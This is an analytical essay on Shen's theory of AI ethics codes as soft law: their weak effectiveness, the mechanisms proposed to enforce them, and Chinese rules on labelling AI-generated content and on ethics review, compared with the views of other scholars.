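Despite all this, Shen wants to keep ethics codes because he thinks statutes alone cannot govern AI. One reason is that technology changes faster than legislatures can respond, while a company or association can publish a code without formal procedure. This argument is in tension with his complaint about fatalism, because he describes AI's advance as seemingly inevitable when he explains why law falls behind. Law can also move quickly. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and China had binding measures on generative AI by the following August. Flexibility is not always an advantage either, because a company can remove a commitment quickly, as Google did when it deleted its weapons clause.

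Shen also defends codes because they can fit particular technologies. He mentions an algorithm in Arkansas that drastically cut care for people with diabetes or cerebral palsy, and YouTube recommendations that spread conspiracy theories. A single statute would suit both cases badly, whereas a health body and a video platform could each write rules for their own systems. But if most codes are as vague as Shen thinks, few use this advantage. The White House even asked companies that largely develop no models to commit to protecting their model weights.

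Shen also values the chance soft law gives to experiment and cooperate. Since many bodies write codes, companies can try different approaches and learn from one another. Stelling and colleagues' work partly supports this, because a company that adopted every leading practice in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. The experiments have produced ideas worth copying, but companies have been slow to copy them. Zeng, Liang and Zhang (2024) also praise soft law as experimental and cooperative, but they list the lack of supervision among its defects. Without supervision, it is hard to know which experiments worked.

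Shen also argues that a code most people accept exerts "factual pressure", which makes refusing it uncomfortable even if nobody can punish the refusal. His theory depends on this, since persuasion has to affect somebody's decisions. The protests at Google show that such pressure can work. But the prospect of criticism did not prevent Google's later reversal or the wider retreat by AI companies. EPIC and the senator's office criticised the reversal, and the press covered the retreat under headlines such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

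Shen's best reason for defending the codes is that they can reach across borders. European law binds a foreign developer only if it wants to do business in Europe, and other legislatures may not copy it. By contrast, companies from China, the United States and elsewhere signed the same commitments at Seoul, which no national legislature could have required of them all. Their agreement to a common text is worth something, but none of the three Chinese signatories had published the promised framework when Zhang and colleagues counted.

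### Can a code be soft law before anyone follows it?

The effectiveness deficit poses a problem for Shen's concept of soft law. If a rule with no effect hardly counts as soft law, then AI ethics codes with a large enough deficit would not be soft law, and the term "effectiveness deficit of soft law" would be contradictory.

Shen replies that persuasion takes time. Few AI ethics codes existed in 2016, and governments, companies and associations around the world have since written them. He thinks this shows a growing moral consensus that people who develop and use AI bear ethical responsibility for it. He compares this to the consensus among scientists about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and calls the spread of the idea "promotional effect" (推介实效). He adds that corporate social responsibility took decades to lose even part of its reputation as whitewash, and that it has since produced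 global standards that many companies must follow.

Shen does not treat promotional effect as compliance. The consensus therefore cannot by itself turn a code into soft law, unless endorsing a code counts as following it. His appeal to time also needs a limit, since anyone can say that people will eventually follow a neglected code. Some commitments have weakened over time. Google removed the weapons clause from its principles in their seventh year, and leading companies weakened their promises to pause as their models grew more capable.

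Shen's wording partly solves the problem, because he requires effect only "within a certain range" (一定范围内), so one could judge each promise separately. The promise to publish a safety framework would probably qualify as soft law, since twelve of twenty signatories kept it, but a promise to pause probably would not if the company withdrew it before it had to pause. But under this approach, nobody could say whether a new code was soft law until researchers had measured compliance.

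Shen's theory would be simpler if he dropped effect from his definition of soft law. Lawyers still call a statute law when the police ignore it, and Shen could likewise call a neglected ethics code soft law that is failing. He would give up very little, since he already separates validity from effectiveness.

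## What would make AI firms and platforms follow soft law?

Because weak incentives lie behind the effectiveness deficit, Shen looks for arrangements that make compliance beneficial or non-compliance uncomfortable without compelling anyone. He cites the political scientist Miriam Hartlapp, who studied EU soft law in the member states and concluded in 2019 that its implementation depends less on its legitimacy than on whether the people who apply it gain from doing so. This finding is awkward for a theory in which soft law binds by persuasion, but Shen can accept it because he never expected persuasion alone to change behaviour. He sorts the arrangements into six types of "implementation mechanism" (实施机制), whereas he had got only three from Luo and Song's six reasons for obedience.

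### Organisations and pressure

Shen begins with organisations, because somebody has to keep a code up to date, promote it and monitor how companies apply it. He doubts that governments will push hard, because they also want the industry to grow, and he suspects that companies care mainly about their reputation. In his account, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team, in 2020 over a paper criticising large language models, and several other senior members of the department then left. He has more faith in independent monitors and in research teams, inside or outside companies, that build ethics into technology. But Gebru's case suggests that being inside a company matters a good deal, because the company can fire researchers over their work.

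Pressure can come from public opinion, confrontation or supervision. Shen thinks public opinion works only if the press can criticise companies openly and if consumers care about AI ethics and can find a more ethical product.

His examples of confrontation don't quite show companies following soft law. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics little more than a week after creating it, because thousands of employees objected to some members' views or connections. The protest worked, but it removed an ethics body. Perhaps little was lost, since the council could not veto projects, as Zeng, Liang and Zhang point out. In 2023, a union representing 11,500 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly to stop studios from replacing writers with tools such as ChatGPT. The writers won a collective agreement, which is not soft law because American courts can enforce it.

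In 2015, Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach proposed a "governance coordinating committee" to provide supervision. It would have looked for gaps between AI governance programmes, warned of new problems and graded results. Nobody set it up, though the Future of Life Institute now does some of the grading through its index.

### Rewards, methods and benchmarks

Shen lists six kinds of incentive. Neutral bodies can certify companies that follow a code, or rate how well they follow it. Buyers can require compliance before they buy. Companies can form alliances to support one another, and funders and journals can favour compliant work. Regulators can be more lenient with companies that take soft law seriously.

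Shen gives no examples of any of these. Zeng, Liang and Zhang give one for certification, a programme of the engineers' association IEEE that awards separate marks for transparency, accountability and handling algorithmic bias. Shen expects purchasing, especially by governments, to work best, because a sale brings in money while a certificate only improves a company's reputation. This seems right, though if a company sells mainly to the state, the state's purchasing conditions are almost compulsory.

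Shen includes technical methods because even a willing engineer may not know how to turn "fairness" into software. Gebru's team proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet recording its purpose, its contents and how the data was collected and processed. Before training a system on a collection of faces, for example, a developer could then notice that it includes few dark-skinned people. Microsoft, Google and IBM tried datasheets internally. ECCOLA, a method from Ville Vakkuri's team in Finland, makes ethics part of ordinary development work by giving developers modules to work through in each short cycle of programming.

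Benchmarks make the rules more specific. Shen's example is a paper in which Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Yasuhisa Hirata found that robots for moving patients out of bed, bathing them or helping them walk each raise different ethical concerns and need separate treatment. Weng and Hirata weren't trying to write a benchmark, as Shen admits, but a manufacturer of bathing robots could use their analysis more easily than a general principle of dignity.

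Methods and benchmarks address the vagueness that Shen blames for part of soft law's effectiveness deficit. They don't strengthen weak incentives, so they will mostly help companies that already want to comply.

### Support from hard law

If a company breaks a public promise about AI ethics, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat that as an unfair or deceptive business practice. Suppose a company announces that it will never sell face recognition to the police, and then secretly does. No law required the promise, but the commission may be able to act because the company misled the public.

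This is probably the strongest of his mechanisms. Unfortunately, a company can protect itself by promising less, or by openly withdrawing a promise, as Google did with its weapons clause. The mechanism therefore puts the most pressure on the companies that make the clearest commitments.

Soft law may also gain force because people expect it to become hard law. Shen cites the international lawyer Andreas Zimmermann, who found that non-binding agreements between states sometimes set out terms that the states would later accept in a treaty. Shen's example for AI is misleading. He writes, without giving a source, that California has put the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, into state legislation. In 2018 the California legislature adopted Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, which expressed support for the principles as guiding values. Such a resolution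 doesn't go to the governor for signature and creates no duties for companies, so it is itself soft law.

The European Union offers a better example. According to Zeng, Liang and Zhang, it based its 2021 proposal for an AI Act on earlier soft law, including the 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. Shen notes that the preamble to the final Act still encourages companies and others to consider those guidelines when they write voluntary standards.

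### Shen on data and platforms

Zeng, Liang and Zhang cite Shen's 2020 article *数据治理与软法* (Data Governance and Soft Law) to support the claim that soft law has difficulty working without hard law as its foundation.

*中国における電子商取引に関する監督管理の概観* (An Overview of the Regulation of E-commerce in China) (Shen, 2018) describes a government that put growth ahead of regulation. Online trade grew from 8.1 trillion yuan in 2012 to 20.2 trillion in 2016, but quality was often poor. When inspectors sampled goods sold online in 2016, 68.3% of the rucksacks failed. Shen compares the regulators to a few lions watching a trillion fleas. The article doesn't apply soft-law theory, although it appeared in a Japanese journal of soft-law research.

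The state therefore relied on platforms to check sellers' identities, make trading rules, settle disputes and preserve evidence. In return for some of this work, it regulated less. For example, individuals who sold through a platform didn't have to register as businesses, because the platform verified and recorded who they were. This is a Chinese example of the lighter regulation that Shen later listed as an incentive, although the law required the platforms to make these checks.

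Shen wanted the legislature to pass an e-commerce law soon, agencies to cooperate, and regulators to share the work with platforms. He also wanted regulators to rely less on coercive tools and more on information about sellers' credit, since sellers with bad reputations lose customers. But the government plan he quotes goes beyond persuasion and includes a sanction, barring untrustworthy traders from the market for a period.

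Shen was uneasy about the platforms' power. He asked whether a platform that regulates sellers on the state's orders is still just a private company, whether it may use its economic strength to make them accept its rules, and whether the legislature should hold this power to standards of fairness and openness. The E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, sets some standards of this kind. A platform must seek opinions before it changes its trading rules and publish the changes at least seven days before they take effect. The law also ended the general exemption from registration, keeping it only for small or occasional sellers and a few other groups. On Shen's 2023 argument, platforms' trading rules are probably neither soft nor hard law.

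### How China made AI labels compulsory

Labelling AI-generated content is a good example of hardening (硬法化), though the rules didn't simply move from soft to hard. Since January 2020, Chinese regulations have required people who publish fake audio or video made with deep learning to mark it conspicuously. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended the duty to AI-generated text, voices and images that could mislead the public. Companies had to label this content, but they had considerable freedom to decide how.

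Soft law filled this gap. In May 2023 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, published platform rules on AI-generated content and an appeal to the rest of the industry. Zeng, Liang and Zhang write that Douyin, Zhihu and Xiaohongshu made labelling rules and tools to comply with the government's interim measures on generative AI. But those measures took effect only in August 2023, so the deep-synthesis rules may better explain why Douyin acted in May. Also in August, the national committee for information security standards issued a voluntary practice guide on visible and hidden labels.

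In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued binding labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025 along with a mandatory national standard that specifies the technical details. Providers of AI services must add a visible label to content that might mislead people and a hidden one to the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find it. If it is missing, they must still warn viewers when the uploader says that AI made the content or when they detect signs that it did.

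The duty to label was already hard law before Douyin wrote its rules, so only the method of labelling went from soft law to hard law. Zeng, Liang and Zhang had predicted that the leading companies' practices would become an important source for a national standard. The order of events fits their prediction but doesn't show how much the drafters took from the platforms.

Making labels mandatory had an obvious advantage. A hidden label is useful only if other platforms look for it and can read it, and a platform that gains nothing from labelling has little reason to join a voluntary scheme. But users can easily remove even a mandatory label by stripping the file's metadata. The measures forbid malicious removal, but some people will do it anyway.

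### Ethics review and a general AI law

Ethics review has also moved towards hard law. Under trial measures in force since December 2023, organisations must set up an ethics committee if their AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions. Some projects, including models that can mobilise public opinion, need a second review by outside experts. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then published draft rules specifically for AI in August 2025. These rules make a procedure compulsory, but the committees must still judge projects by broad principles much like those in the 2021 ethical norms.

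An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving AI ethics norms and strengthening safety regulation, but the clause sets no penalty for companies that ignore the norms. Jiang Ming'an would presumably call the clause soft law inside hard law.

China still appears to have no general AI law in late 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 replaced it with a looser aim of legislating for the healthy development of AI. China continues to govern AI through specific regulations, technical standards and soft law.

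### Would Shen's mechanisms work in China?

Most of Shen's cases come from the United States or Europe, and he acknowledges that they depend on local conditions. Critical journalism needs open public debate, independent monitors need institutions that tolerate them, and employee protest needs a suitable relationship between companies and staff. He doesn't examine how far China meets these conditions.

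Jiang Xiaojuan describes a Chinese case in which user pressure worked. In early 2025 the user agreement of Yuanbao, Tencent's AI assistant, gave the company a permanent and irrevocable right to use whatever people uploaded or generated. Users objected, and some called for a boycott. According to Jiang, the government said nothing throughout the dispute. Between 1 and 5 March Tencent revised the agreement three times, recognised the rights of users and other owners in the content, turned off by default the use of content to improve its models, and apologised.

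Chinese users can make a large company back down within a week, at least over a consumer complaint that doesn't challenge the authorities. Evidence of independent supervision is harder to find. Zeng, Liang and Zhang report that Tencent, Alibaba and the face-recognition company Megvii all set up ethics committees, but found no published review case or transparency report from any of the three. The Internet Society of China has issued dozens of pacts and appeals, and companies have rarely reported finding these useful in practice.

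Jiang is more optimistic than Shen about what companies and users can do by themselves. Jiang proposes "distributed governance", in which organisations with similar values form many separate communities, each with its own rules, and use technical tools such as shared safety tests to establish trust. Reputation and competition would make members follow the rules, because users can switch to another AI model with a few clicks. This would meet Shen's condition that consumers have a choice. However, many of the people AI harms are not its users. A woman whose face appears in a fake video can't protect herself by switching to another model, and whoever made the video is unlikely to join a community of well-intentioned members.

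Jiang leaves serious abuse to the state, and would require companies to disclose how their algorithms work and give selected researchers access to platform data. That could give the independent monitors in Shen's scheme information to examine.

Zeng, Liang and Zhang want hard law to play a larger part. They complain that standards bodies often settle a text among insiders before asking for public comment, which leaves small companies with little say. As a warning, they cite a pledge that sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed in July 2023 not to disrupt the market with "abnormal" prices. After members of the public questioned whether this was legal, the industry association deleted the clause as contrary to the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law, so under Shen's first condition it had never been valid.

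They propose that associations, companies and standards bodies file their soft law with regulators, who would review it and strike down unlawful rules. They also want wider consultation, and statutes that refer to existing technical standards. Similarly, *人工智能领域中软法治理的国际实践与中国思索* (2026) (International Practices and China's Reflections on Soft Law Governance in AI) recommends combining soft and hard law and adjusting the mix over time.

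Shen could agree with much of this, given how Zeng, Liang and Zhang cite his 2020 article. But review would make soft law somewhat slower and give officials more influence over what counts as the public good. Zeng and his co-authors themselves worry that regulators may use soft law to impose hard regulation without the legislative process. Limiting the review to conflicts with existing law would reduce this danger.

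Hard law also gives soft law less support if officials don't enforce it. In *中国经济法治的问题及其改进方向* (Problems of China's Economic Rule of Law and How to Improve It), Zhang Shouwen (2018) argues that Chinese economic law is already too flexible, because some statutes are lenient and officials apply others loosely. His examples include online lending platforms, where low entry requirements and a lack of supervision led to frequent fraud and illegal fundraising. Zhang is writing about hard law, and he would keep some flexibility to leave room for new kinds of business. But if he is right, companies may reasonably doubt that the state will act when they break their promises.

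Offering lighter regulation as a reward has the same problem. Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* (The Rule-of-Law Logic of Inclusive and Prudent Regulation in the Digital Economy), explains that since 2020 Chinese regulations have directed officials to be "inclusive and prudent" towards new technologies and business models in general. Liu supports this policy but warns that its flexibility can make regulation unpredictable. A company can't earn leniency by following an ethics code if it would receive leniency anyway. Zeng, Liang and Zhang suggest the more definite reward of reducing or waiving penalties for companies that comply with soft law, but this will only attract companies that expect a penalty.
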